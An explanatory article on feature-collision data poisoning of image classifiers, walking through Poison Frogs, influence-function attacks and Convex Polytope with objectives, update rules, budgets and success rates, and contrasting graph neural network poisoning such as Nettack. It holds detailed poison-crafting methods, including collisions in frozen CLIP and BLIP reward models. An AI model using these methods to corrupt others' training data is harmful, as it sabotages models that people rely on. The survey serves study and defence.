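# Feature-collision data poisoning in image classifiers, and why it does not transfer directly to graphs

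## What is data poisoning, and what do image and graph classifiers learn from?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker slips altered or invented examples into the data, the system's owner unknowingly trains on them, and the finished model makes mistakes that serve the attacker. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Much of the current worry is about training data collected from the web, which nobody checks item by item. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker may only have to post a picture and wait for a data-collecting program to find it. *Just How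 Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

Feature collision is a poisoning attack developed for neural networks that classify images. The attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled training image so that it looks the same to a person, but the network represents it almost as it represents some other image. After training, the network gives that other image the wrong label. The method works by adjusting pixels, but much data comes as graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges, such as papers linked by citations or people linked by friendships. An attacker cannot simply copy the image method to graphs. Some of the obstacles may be inherent to graphs, while others may only be engineering work that nobody has done yet. Telling them apart requires some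 understanding of how both kinds of classifier learn.

### How an image classifier works

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, divides a neural network that classifies images into a feature extractor and a classifier. The feature extractor φ is usually everything up to the second-to-last layer. It turns an image x into a list of numbers, φ(x). In InceptionV3, a widely used network, this list has 2,048 entries. The space of all such lists is called the feature space.

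The final layer is linear. For each class c, it has a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, which it uses to compute the score w_c · φ(x) + b_c. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in feature space, even if it is complicated in pixel space. Feature collision depends on the fact that two images with nearly the same φ get nearly the same scores, even if they look different to a person.

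The owner of the classifier, whom the literature calls the victim, can train it in three ways. In frozen-feature transfer learning, the victim downloads a network that someone else has trained, leaves φ unchanged and trains only a new final layer. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim starts from the same downloaded network but trains all the layers. In from-scratch training, all the layers start from random values. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared the three methods on 16 network designs and 12 image datasets. Fine-tuning beat frozen features in 179 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, and beat training from scratch in 189. The margin over training from scratch was sometimes small. On a dataset of car models, the best network reached 93.3% accuracy with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch.

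Frozen features are rarely the most accurate choice, but they take little computation to use, and Shafahi and colleagues describe the procedure as common in industry where data are scarce. Researchers still use it to evaluate new vision networks. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an average of 93.0% over 12 small datasets from linear classifiers on frozen features. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) trains one linear layer on top of a frozen network to recognise the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

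The choice of regime determines whether φ stays fixed. If the victim freezes a public network, an attacker can download the same network and compute an image's exact position in feature space. Under the other two regimes, φ changes as the victim trains on the poisoned data.

### Kinds of attack

Suppose an attacker wants a car's vision system to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model, for instance by putting stickers on the sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training images and leaves the sign unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters both the training images and the sign. The attacker puts a small patch, called the trigger, on some training images so that the network learns to associate it with speed limits, and later sticks the same patch on a real stop sign.

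Shafahi and colleagues argue that poisoning matters when the attacker cannot control the test input. A retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email cannot edit that email, but can send messages that end up in the filter's training data.

Poisoning attacks differ in how much damage they aim for. An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls an availability attack, tries to reduce the model's overall accuracy. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) did this to an older kind of classifier by moving training points in the direction that most increased its error. Victims tend to notice such an attack because accuracy drops. A targeted attack changes the prediction for one test input, called the target, or for a handful of inputs, and leaves other predictions unchanged. For example, the filter blocks the competitor's email but sorts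 all other mail as before.

An attacker who controls the labels can easily carry out a targeted attack by adding a copy of the target to the training set under the wrong label and letting the network memorise it. A clean-label attack rules this out, because a careful labeller must still give every altered example the label it carries. The attacker instead alters a clean training image, called the base, from the class they want the network to assign to the target, called the base class. The altered image is called the poison. If the base shows a frog, a person must still label the poison "frog".

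Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box case, the attacker knows everything about the victim's system, including the training data and the model's design. In the black-box case, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally, and may see only its outputs, as with a commercial image-labelling service. A black-box attacker usually trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's, builds the poisons against it, and hopes they also work on the victim's model. Cases in between are called grey-box, though researchers define the categories differently. For example, Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network and its parameters but not the training data, which is grey-box by NIST's definitions but white-box according to Schwarzschild and colleagues.

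Finally, attacks need a limit on how much the attacker may change, the perturbation budget. Three measures are standard. L0 counts the entries that changed, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L∞ is the largest single change. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which holds 3,072 values between 0 and 255:

| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value goes from 0 to 255 | 1 | 255 | 255 |
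| Every value moves by 8 | 3,072 | about 443 | 8 |

The second change is larger by two of the three measures but much harder to see, which is why researchers prefer L∞ for images. Schwarzschild and colleagues limit the attacks in their benchmark to a change of 8/255 per value. On graphs, the usual budget is an L0 limit, such as five edges added or removed.

### What a graph classifier learns from

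The standard teaching example is Cora, a graph of scientific papers. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the task is to sort the papers by subject. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a version with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven subjects. Training uses the subject labels of only 20 papers per class, 140 in all.

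Two matrices hold the data. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every paper, with a one where a citation links two papers and a zero elsewhere. Researchers usually ignore the direction of citations, so a citation from paper i to paper j puts a one at both (i, j) and (j, i), as *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (2016) describes. The matrix X has a row for every paper and a column for each of 1,433 words, and records which words occur in each paper. These raw node features are inputs, like pixels, and are distinct from the feature space inside the network.

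A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation for each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is the usual example. One layer computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW), where Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2).

H holds one row of numbers per node and starts out as X. W is a table of learned weights shared by all nodes, and σ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that sets negative values to zero. Â mixes each node's row with those of its neighbours. Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself, so a paper keeps some of its own information. D̃ is a diagonal matrix of each node's number of links, including the self-link. It scales the entries so that two linked nodes with d and d′ links mix with weight 1/√(d·d′).

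A paper with three neighbours, for example, has d = 4, and its own row gets weight 1/4. A neighbour whose only citation link is to this paper has d′ = 2 and gets weight 1/√8, about 0.35. A neighbour with 15 citation links has d′ = 16 and gets weight 1/8. Each layer replaces a node's numbers with a weighted blend of its own and its neighbours', then transforms the blend. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, note that a plain average over the node and its neighbours gives nearly the same rule.

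Kipf and Welling stack two such layers, so each prediction depends on every node within two citation steps. The network can still be divided into φ and a linear final layer if φ is a node's numbers after the second blending and before the last table of weights is applied. But φ now depends on both A and X, whereas an image's φ(x) depends only on that image.

The description above applies to node classification, where each node in one large graph has a label. In graph classification, the training data are many separate graphs, each with its own label, such as molecules labeled toxic or harmless. Each molecule is an independent example, much as an image is. Most work on graph poisoning deals with node classification, where the examples are connected to one another.

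Node classification also has two training regimes. In transductive learning, the test nodes are in the graph during training, with their features and edges but without their labels. In inductive learning, new nodes are added after training. Hamilton and colleagues designed their method for the inductive case and tested it on new Reddit posts, among other data. Cora is transductive by design, and so is much of the research that uses it.

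This makes evasion and poisoning harder to distinguish. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, observe that in the transductive setting an attack on the test data is also an attack on the training data, because the model trains on both. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, add that a classifier that has already seen the clean test nodes can store the clean graph and use it in place of any altered one, so no test-time attack will have any effect. Evasion is therefore an odd thing to measure in this setting, and poisoning is more natural. Researchers still measure both. For example, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) keeps the transductive setting and scores an evasion and a poisoning version of every attack.

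### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Poisoning has the same mathematical form on images and on graphs. The attacker picks the data first, the victim then trains, and only after training does it become clear whether the attack worked. For images, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another, a bilevel problem. In slightly simplified notation:

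choose poisons P from the allowed set C to minimise L_attack(θ*), where θ* = the parameters θ that minimise L_train(θ; D ∪ P).

D is the clean training data, and C might contain all images within 8/255 of their bases. L_train is the victim's ordinary training loss. L_attack is small when the trained network puts the target in the base class. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) give the graph version in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, where the attacker chooses an altered graph Ĝ that differs from the original by at most a set number of edges. Ĝ appears in both losses because the victim trains on the altered graph and also makes predictions on it. In the image version, the target in L_attack is an image the attacker has not altered.

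Because of the inner problem, an attacker in principle has to retrain the victim's model to find out whether a small change to a poison helps. *Wild Patterns* (2017) identifies this repeated training as the reason gradient-based poisoning takes so much more computation than evasion. Biggio and colleagues could avoid this retraining because the solution of their simpler classifier has known mathematical properties, from which they derived the direction in which to move the poison. Deep networks have no such formula, so an attacker can either simulate some steps of training and work backwards through them, which takes a lot of memory, or find a shortcut.

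Feature collision is one of the shortcuts. The attacker considers only where φ places the poison and the target, without simulating training, and relies on the victim's final layer, once trained on the poison, to give the target the poison's label. Goldblum and colleagues treat it as a heuristic for the two-level problem. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of six families of poisoning method, alongside label flipping and direct bilevel optimisation.

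In April 2018, Shafahi and colleagues published Poison Frogs, the original feature-collision attack on images. In May, Zügner and colleagues published its graph counterpart, Nettack, which alters edges and node features to change the label of a chosen node. They presented it as the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. Like Poison Frogs, Nettack avoids the inner problem, but it does so by planning its changes against a fixed surrogate model instead of using feature collision. Research on image and graph attacks has stayed largely separate. In 2025, NIST reviewed the main targeted clean-label attacks and found that, with one exception, researchers had tested them only on continuous image data.

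## How does one altered training image make a classifier mislabel another image?

Shafahi and colleagues first tried their attack on frozen-feature transfer learning, where the victim trains only a new final layer. Suppose the victim wants to tell dogs from fish, and the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, the base b, and adjusts its pixels until φ maps it to nearly the same point in feature space as t. The resulting poison, p, still looks like a dog and carries the label "dog". To fit that label, the final layer must place p on the dog side of its boundary. Because t is so close to p in feature space, it tends to end up on the dog side too.

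### What the attacker minimises

To make the poison, the attacker looks for an image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term is the squared L2 distance between x and the target in feature space, which is zero when the two collide exactly. The second is the squared L2 distance between x and the base in pixel space.

The attacker needs both terms. Minimising only the first could produce the target itself, which a labeller would call a fish, and minimising only the second would produce the unaltered dog, which does no harm. The number β sets the balance between them. A small β brings the poison very close to the target's features but may make it look odd, while a large β keeps it looking clean but may leave it too far from the target. Shafahi and colleagues tuned β until the poison would pass as an ordinary photograph.

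β also puts the two distances on a common scale, because an image has many more pixel values than features. In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues set β to 0.25 × (2,048/d)², where 2,048 is the number of features and d is the number of pixel values in the base image. For a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, which has 270,000 values, β is about 0.000014.

### Why a dog can have the features of a fish

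It is not obvious that the attacker can make both terms small at once. Since φ reduces hundreds of thousands of pixel values to 2,048 numbers, many images must share nearly the same features. But this does not explain why an image that shares the fish's features should look just like a given dog.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had already found that such images are easy to make. They minimised the same feature distance while letting each pixel value change by at most 10 out of 255. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network gave 95% of the altered images the label of the image they imitated, and none their original label. In feature space, the altered image was often the nearest neighbour of the image it imitated. Sabour and colleagues studied how a trained network handles these images, whereas Shafahi and colleagues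 put them into the training data.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that the effect depends on how the network was trained. They altered one photograph to minimise its feature distance to another, with no penalty on pixel changes. On an ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the first photograph. On a network of the same design that they had trained to withstand small changes to its inputs, the result came to look like the second photograph. When they limited the pixel changes on this second network, they could not match the features closely until the limit was much larger than the changes it had been trained to withstand. Both networks reduce an image to the same number of features, so the reduction alone cannot explain why collisions are easy. Ordinary training leaves φ sensitive to pixel changes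 that people do not notice, and feature collision exploits this.

### How the algorithm finds a poison

The algorithm starts with x equal to the base and repeats two steps, with λ as the step size:

1. **Forward step:** x̂ = x − λ∇‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖²
2. **Backward step:** x = (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ)

The forward step is ordinary gradient descent. The gradient ∇ measures how a small change to each pixel value would affect the feature distance, and the step moves each value in the direction that reduces that distance. The backward step then moves the image part of the way back to the base by taking a weighted average of x̂ and b, with more weight on b when λβ is larger. For example, if λβ is 0.25 and a pixel value is 100 in the base and 110 after the forward step, the backward step changes it to (110 + 0.25 × 100)/1.25 = 108.

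The procedure comes from a general method for minimising a sum of two functions f + g, which Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk (2014) describe in *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation*. Here f is the feature distance and g is the pixel penalty. After a gradient step on f, the method chooses the x that minimises

λg(x) + ½‖x − x̂‖².

This reduces g without moving far from x̂. If g(x) = β‖x − b‖², as in the attacker's objective, then setting the gradient to zero gives

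2λβ(x − b) + (x − x̂) = 0, and so x = (x̂ + 2λβb)/(1 + 2λβ).

The published step has λβ where this derivation gives 2λβ. The published version is the exact backward step for a penalty of (β/2)‖x − b‖², so the algorithm as printed solves the objective with β half as large. This makes no practical difference because the attacker tunes β by looking at the resulting images.

An ordinary gradient step on the pixel penalty would instead multiply the gap between x and b by 1 − 2λβ. When 2λβ is larger than 1, that step overshoots the base, and when it is larger than 2, the gap grows with every repetition. The backward step always lands between x̂ and b, however large β is. Goldstein and colleagues' proof that the method converges to the best solution requires f to be convex, roughly bowl-shaped, and the feature distance of a deep network is not. The algorithm may therefore settle on a poison that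 is better than similar images but not the best possible. The attack does not depend on this particular optimiser. A conference reviewer of Shafahi and colleagues' paper asked why they had not used a more common one such as Adam, and *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) later used Adam for a related attack.

Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 repetitions, or as soon as the poison was within 3 units of the target in feature space. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two of their training images. Most images have no neighbour that close, so the finished poison should be nearer to most targets than any clean training image is.

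### Why a near-collision is enough

With two classes, only the difference between their scores matters. Let

s(x) = w · φ(x) + k,

where w is the dog weights minus the fish weights and k is the dog constant minus the fish constant. The classifier predicts "dog" when s(x) is positive, and the boundary is where s(x) = 0.

Suppose the trained layer gives the poison a score of s(p) = m, with m above zero, and the features of the poison and the target differ by at most δ, so that ‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖ ≤ δ. Then

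s(t) = s(p) + w · (φ(t) − φ(p)) ≥ m − ‖w‖δ.

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant k. The inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is at least minus the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The classifier therefore labels the target "dog" whenever δ is smaller than m/‖w‖.

For example, let ‖w‖ = 2, m = 3 and δ = 1. The target's score is then at least 3 − 2 × 1 = 1, so the classifier labels the fish a dog. The guarantee holds for any δ below 1.5. With δ = 2 the bound falls to −1, so the attack may or may not work.

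The ratio m/‖w‖ is the distance in feature space from the poison to the boundary, also called the poison's margin. So the condition is that the target is closer to the poison than the boundary is, which is how Zhu and colleagues state it. Doubling every weight and the constant doubles both m and ‖w‖, leaving the ratio unchanged. A classifier can therefore become more confident about the poison without helping the attacker. Moving the boundary further from the poison does help the attacker. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the base class paired with each other class.

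The bound assumes the worst case, in which the whole difference between φ(p) and φ(t) points straight towards the boundary. A difference of any size that runs parallel to the boundary has no effect on the score. An attacker who knew w could ignore such differences, but the attacker makes the poison before the victim trains the final layer, so it is safest to shrink the difference in all 2,048 directions. Zhu and colleagues point out that this imposes a very large number of constraints on a single image, and that the optimiser sometimes meets them by leaving visible traces of the target in the poison.

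Placing poisons close to the target does not guarantee success. Zhu and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the poisons are the training points nearest to the target, but the trained decision boundary still separates them from it. They also prove that every linear classifier that fits the poisons will give the target their label only if the target's feature vector is a weighted average of theirs. A single poison therefore guarantees success only if its feature vector exactly matches the target's. If the two differ, success depends on how far the trained boundary lies from the poison, which the attacker does not control.

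### The dog-versus-fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a dog-versus-fish classification task from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017). Koh and Liang had picked these classes because they look so different. The victim classifier combined a frozen InceptionV3 feature extractor with a new final layer trained on 900 ImageNet photographs of each class. Shafahi and colleagues removed test images that also appeared in the training set, since a duplicate could have served as both base and target and made the attack trivial. This left 698 dog and 401 fish test images.

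Each of these 1,099 images served as the target once. Each time, the researchers took a base image from the other class, made one poison from it and added the poison to the 1,800 clean images. They then trained the final layer from random starting weights for 100 passes through the data. The bases also came from the test set, so the attacker did not need access to the victim's images.

All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Accuracy on the test images started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2% on average, and by 0.4% at worst. A loss of 0.2% is about two images out of 1,099, and the target may be one of them. At 99.5% accuracy, the clean classifier would already have mislabelled five or six of the targets, which is too few to matter.

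Shafahi and colleagues compared the weight vector of the poisoned final layer with that of a layer trained on clean data. The angle between the two averaged 23 degrees, and most of the rotation happened in the first pass through the data. They took this as confirmation that the boundary rotates to include the poison and includes the target with it. Some of the rotation may come from random starting weights, because the final layer had more weights than training examples, so two layers trained on clean data from different starting weights could also end up at an angle to each other.

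A boundary can turn by 23 degrees and still misplace only a couple of images. Koh and Liang's observation about their own attack on the same task suggests why. Their altered images moved in directions in which the training images hardly vary. If few clean images lie far out in some direction, the boundary can tilt that way without crossing many of them.

### More weights than training examples

Shafahi and colleagues caution that attackers cannot generally expect a 100% success rate, even when the features are frozen. In their experiment, the final layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, including the poison. If every dog must score exactly 1 and every fish exactly −1, each example gives one linear equation in the weights. With 1,801 equations and 2,048 unknowns, a solution exists as long as no feature vector is a linear combination of the others. The layer can therefore fit every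 label in the training set, including the "dog" label on a poison image whose features lie among those of the fish.

The paper's condition, that there are no duplicate images, is not quite sufficient in theory. But in practice the training loss fell below 0.00001, and the trained layer classified every training example correctly. The poison was always on the dog side, so m was always positive.

A victim model with far more training examples than weights may be harder to attack, because its final layer may not fit them all. The layer could easily misclassify a poison image labelled "dog" whose features lie among those of hundreds of fish. If it leaves the poison on the fish side, the target stays there too and the attack fails. Koh and Liang likewise expected their attack to become harder as the training set grew. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested feature collision on CIFAR-10,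 a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. It succeeded in only 15–35% of trials, though their set-up differed in other ways too.

Shafahi and colleagues also added a third class, using 900 photographs of cats. Their attacks succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets. Accuracy on clean test images was 96.4%. They argue that extra classes can even help the attacker, because each class adds 2,048 weights to the final layer. By their count, the three-class final layer had 6,144 weights for 2,700 clean examples.

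That count overstates the layer's freedom because only differences between the classes' weights affect a prediction, which leaves 4,096 free numbers. Each example's labeled class must also outscore two rival classes instead of one, so 2,701 examples impose 5,402 conditions, and algebra alone no longer guarantees a fit. The attack still worked every time, which suggests that surplus weights help but aren't strictly necessary. Most photographs of dogs, cats and fish are easy to separate, and a layer that separates them by a wide margin can still adjust to fit one awkward example.

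The attack also depends on φ staying fixed. If the victim retrains all the layers, the poison image's features can move back among those of the dog images, and one poison image is generally not enough. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites Poison Frogs as the precedent for its attack on text-to-image generators. That attack creates collisions in CLIP and BLIP, two public networks that developers often keep frozen inside the reward models that score generated images during training.

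### Comparison with influence functions

Koh and Liang had attacked the same classifier a year earlier by estimating the effect of training directly. An influence function, a tool from statistics, approximates how a trained model would change if one training example changed slightly, without retraining the model. If the attacker changes the pixels of a training image z by a small amount Δ, the loss on the target changes by roughly

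−(1/n) ∇_θL(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇_x∇_θL(z)] Δ.

Here n is the number of training examples, θ is the trained weights, and L is the loss. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The bracket converts the change in pixels into a change in the pull that z exerts on the weights during training. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that change into a shift in the final weights. The first factor converts the shift into a change in the target's loss. Koh and Liang repeatedly changed the pixels of z slightly in the direction that raised the target's loss, retraining the final layer after each change.

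With one altered image they flipped 335 of 591 test predictions, or 57%. With two altered images they flipped 77%, and with ten they flipped all but one. Shafahi and colleagues set their own 100% beside the 57%, but the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Koh and Liang | Shafahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image altered | One of the 1,800 training images | A new image, added as the 1,801st |
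| Limit on the change | Must round to the same 8-bit pixel values | L2 penalty, or at most 2/255 per value |
| What the attacker uses | The network, the training data and repeated retraining | The frozen network |
| Success with one image | 57% | 100% |

A conference reviewer objected that the two attacks were not directly comparable, because Koh and Liang had limited the largest change to any pixel while Shafahi and colleagues penalised the L2 distance. Another reviewer added that people may still notice a change with a small L2 distance. The paper's supplement partly answers both objections by testing a version of the attack that minimises only the feature distance and keeps every pixel value within 2 of the base, on a scale of 0 to 255. Clipping replaces the backward step, so if a pixel's base value is 100 and the forward step moves it to 110, clipping brings it back to 102. This version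 still had a 100% success rate.

Shafahi and colleagues say that Koh and Liang used the limit of 2, but Koh and Liang describe a stricter one. Their altered images had to have the same 8-bit representation as the originals, so saving one as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the change. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 57% and 100% comes from the method and how much from the looser limit. Feature collision did better despite the disadvantage of not using the training data.

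The two attacks have a similar effect inside the network. Koh and Liang's changes were less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class in pixel space, but about as large as that distance in feature space. Koh and Liang noted that a defender might detect such images by examining their features, and the same check could be applied to a poison that has moved from the dogs to the fish in feature space.

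The attack most similar to feature collision at the time was StingRay, which Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) introduced in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. StingRay also starts from correctly labelled examples near the target and alters some of their features to resemble it. Suciu and colleagues applied it to images, malware detection and other tasks. One reviewer considered the two attacks conceptually very similar. Shafahi and colleagues replied in their paper that StingRay needed poisons to fill at least 12.5% of every batch of training data, while feature collision needed less than 0.1% of the training set.

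### Poisons and adversarial examples

An attacker who could edit the fish photograph would not need to poison the training data, because they could alter the photograph slightly until the trained classifier labeled it a dog. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example, and evasion attacks usually use one. The project page for the poisoning attack, the University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), gives the example of a security gate with face recognition, where evasion would be difficult because staff can ask people to take off hats and sunglasses.

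A poison image is itself an adversarial example for a clean classifier, because it shows a dog but the classifier would label it a fish. If the attacker submitted it at test time, this misclassification would be the only effect. In the training set, the image is correctly labeled as a dog, so training corrects the mistake in the victim's classifier.

This is close to adversarial training, a standard defence in which developers train a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Shafahi and colleagues observe that training on poisons makes the network harder to fool with dog images altered to have the features of a fish. But with φ frozen, the final layer can learn to classify the poison as a dog only by moving the boundary, so the real fish, which is at almost the same point in feature space, is classified as a dog too.

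## What happens when the network is retrained in full or unknown to the attacker?

The dog-versus-fish attack was easier because φ stayed fixed during training and the attacker had an exact copy of it. But φ changes if the victim fine-tunes every layer, and the attacker has no exact copy if the victim uses a network the attacker doesn't know. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers adapted feature collision to both situations with partial success. Some of them then abandoned collisions and designed poisons that steer the training process itself.

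### Why one poison fails under end-to-end fine-tuning

Shafahi and colleagues studied end-to-end fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with a scaled-down AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The victim started from weights already fitted to the clean images, then trained all the layers for ten more passes over the data with the poison added. In the example they examined most closely, the target was an airplane and the base was a frog.

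Before fine-tuning, the poison and the airplane overlapped in feature space, so the optimiser had produced a collision. Fine-tuning moved the poison back among the frogs and left the airplane among the other airplanes. The boundary in the final layer barely moved, unlike in the frozen-feature attack.

With frozen features, the distance δ between the poison and the target in feature space cannot change, so training can only move the decision boundary. When all the layers can change, training can fit the poison by increasing δ instead. The collision depended on early layers that respond too strongly to small pixel changes, and fine-tuning on the poison under the label "frog" corrects this response, separating the poison from the target again.

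### Fifty poisons and a faint overlay

Shafahi and colleagues made the attack work by combining the optimisation with two additions. The first is a watermark, a faint overlay of the target on each base image:

b′ = γt + (1 − γ)b.

With an opacity γ of 30%, a pixel with value 100 in the base and 200 in the target becomes 130. The attacker then optimises the poison from this blended image b′ instead of the base b. The early layers can learn to ignore a perturbation that exploits their flaws, but the overlay gives the poison some of the target's real features, which are harder for those layers to tell apart from the target itself.

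The second addition is to use about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To resist the attack, the network must learn features that separate the target from all 50 while keeping the target among images of its own class. A moderately sized network often fails to do this. With 50 poisons and a 30% overlay, about 60% of attacks made the network label a bird as a dog. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and fell when the overlay was fainter.

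Unlike the attack on frozen features, these attacks work because fine-tuning pulls the target across the final boundary along with the poisons. The boundary itself still turns by only fractions of a degree. The target is easier to pull across if it is unusual for its class. When Shafahi and colleagues targeted the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, 70% of attacks succeeded, compared with 53% for randomly chosen airplanes.

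The overlay makes the attack harder to call clean-label. At 30% opacity, it can change a pixel value by up to 76 on a scale of 0 to 255, more than nine times the common limit of 8. Shafahi and colleagues report that people often cannot recognise a 30% overlay in such small images, but they concede that the frogs with airplane overlays do not always look clean. A 50% overlay is noticeable.

They also removed one ingredient at a time from a successful attack on an airplane image. The attack failed without the overlay and also when they kept the overlay but skipped the optimisation. It failed again when all 50 poisons came from the same base, which they compare to adversarial training on that one image. This attack therefore needed all three ingredients, but the test does not show how much each contributes in general. It covers only one target, and the clean network gave that target's correct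 class only about 70% probability.

### Why collisions do not carry over to other networks

An attacker who does not know the victim's network can make a collision in a surrogate network, but the optimiser tunes the pixel changes to the surrogate's sensitivities. The victim's network has different weights and perhaps a different number of features, so two images that are close in the surrogate's feature space may be far apart in the victim's. The poison still looks like a dog and the target like a fish, so a network without the surrogate's sensitivities will distinguish them.

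Zhu and colleagues had some reason to hope that poisons would transfer, because networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. They first tried making each poison collide with the target in several surrogate networks at once. But this multiplies the already large number of conditions each poison must meet, and the collision may still fail in the victim's network. They therefore looked for a weaker condition that would still cause the target to be misclassified.

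### Surrounding the target

Their solution, Convex Polytope, uses several poisons that surround the target in feature space without having to be close to it. Let u₁, …, u_k be the feature vectors of k poisons, and v that of the target. The convex hull of the poisons is the set of all their weighted averages

c₁u₁ + … + c_ku_k,

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. For two poisons, the hull is the line segment between them. For three, it is usually a triangle.

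In full, their theorem on weighted averages is that the following two statements are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the base label also gives it to the target.
2. The target's feature vector lies in the poisons' convex hull.

To see that the second implies the first, take any linear classifier that labels all the poisons "dog". Let s(z) = w · z + a be the dog score minus the score of a rival class, so that s(u_j) is positive for every poison. If v lies in the hull, then

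s(v) = w · (Σ c_ju_j) + a = Σ c_j(w · u_j + a) = Σ c_js(u_j) > 0.

The constant a can move inside the sum because the weights add up to 1. For example, if two poisons have scores of 1 and 3 and the target is halfway between them, the target's score is 2, however far the poisons are from it. The same holds for every rival class, so the classifier labels the target "dog".

For the other direction, suppose v lies outside the hull. Let q be the point of the hull nearest to v, and let d = v − q. For any poison u_j, a small step τ from q towards u_j stays inside the hull. The squared distance from there to v is

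‖d‖² − 2τ d · (u_j − q) + τ²‖u_j − q‖².

If d · (u_j − q) were positive, a small enough τ would bring this below ‖d‖², which is impossible because q is the nearest point. So d · (u_j − q) ≤ 0 for every poison. Now consider the classifier with

s(z) = ½‖d‖² − d · (z − q).

The classifier's score is at least ½‖d‖² at every poison and −½‖d‖² at the target. It therefore labels all the poisons "dog" but not the target, so the first statement is false. If there are more than two classes, the others can have constants so low that the classifier never predicts them.

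The printed proof mistakenly gives the rate of change of the distance at q as zero, when it only has to be non-negative. This small error does not affect the result.

The theorem's guarantee holds only if the target lies in the hull in the victim's feature space, not just in the surrogate's, and the victim's classifier gives every poison the base label. An attack can still succeed if the target lies outside the hull. In that case, the theorem shows only that some classifier would withstand the attack, and the victim may not learn that classifier.

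### Finding the polytope

For m surrogates with feature extractors φ₁, …, φ_m, the attacker chooses poisons p_j and weights c_ij to minimise

½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ c_ij φᵢ(p_j)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

The weights for each surrogate must be non-negative and sum to 1, and each poison must stay within a fixed L∞ distance of its base. Dividing by ‖φᵢ(t)‖² stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. The weights can differ between surrogates, so the target can be near a corner of the hull in one network and near the middle in another.

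The algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating the poisons. It first holds the poisons fixed and finds the best weights for each surrogate, using the forward-backward method from Poison Frogs. It then takes one gradient step on the poisons' pixels and clips any change that exceeds the limit.

Using more surrogates improves the chance of transfer but takes more memory. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept dropout on while making the poisons. Dropout turns off neurons at random, so each surrogate behaves as a slightly different network at every step. They trained six network designs at three dropout rates each, which gave 18 surrogates.

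In the main experiment, the victim adapted a network trained on CIFAR-10 to a new set of 500 images, five of which were poisons. The poisons were ships, the targets were 50 frogs, and each pixel value could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the 8/255 limit. Zhu and colleagues tested eight victim networks. Six had the same designs as the surrogates but different weights, and two had designs the attacker had not used. With frozen features, the ensemble version of feature collision succeeded on no more than half of the targets for any victim. Convex Polytope succeeded on about half or more for most victims.

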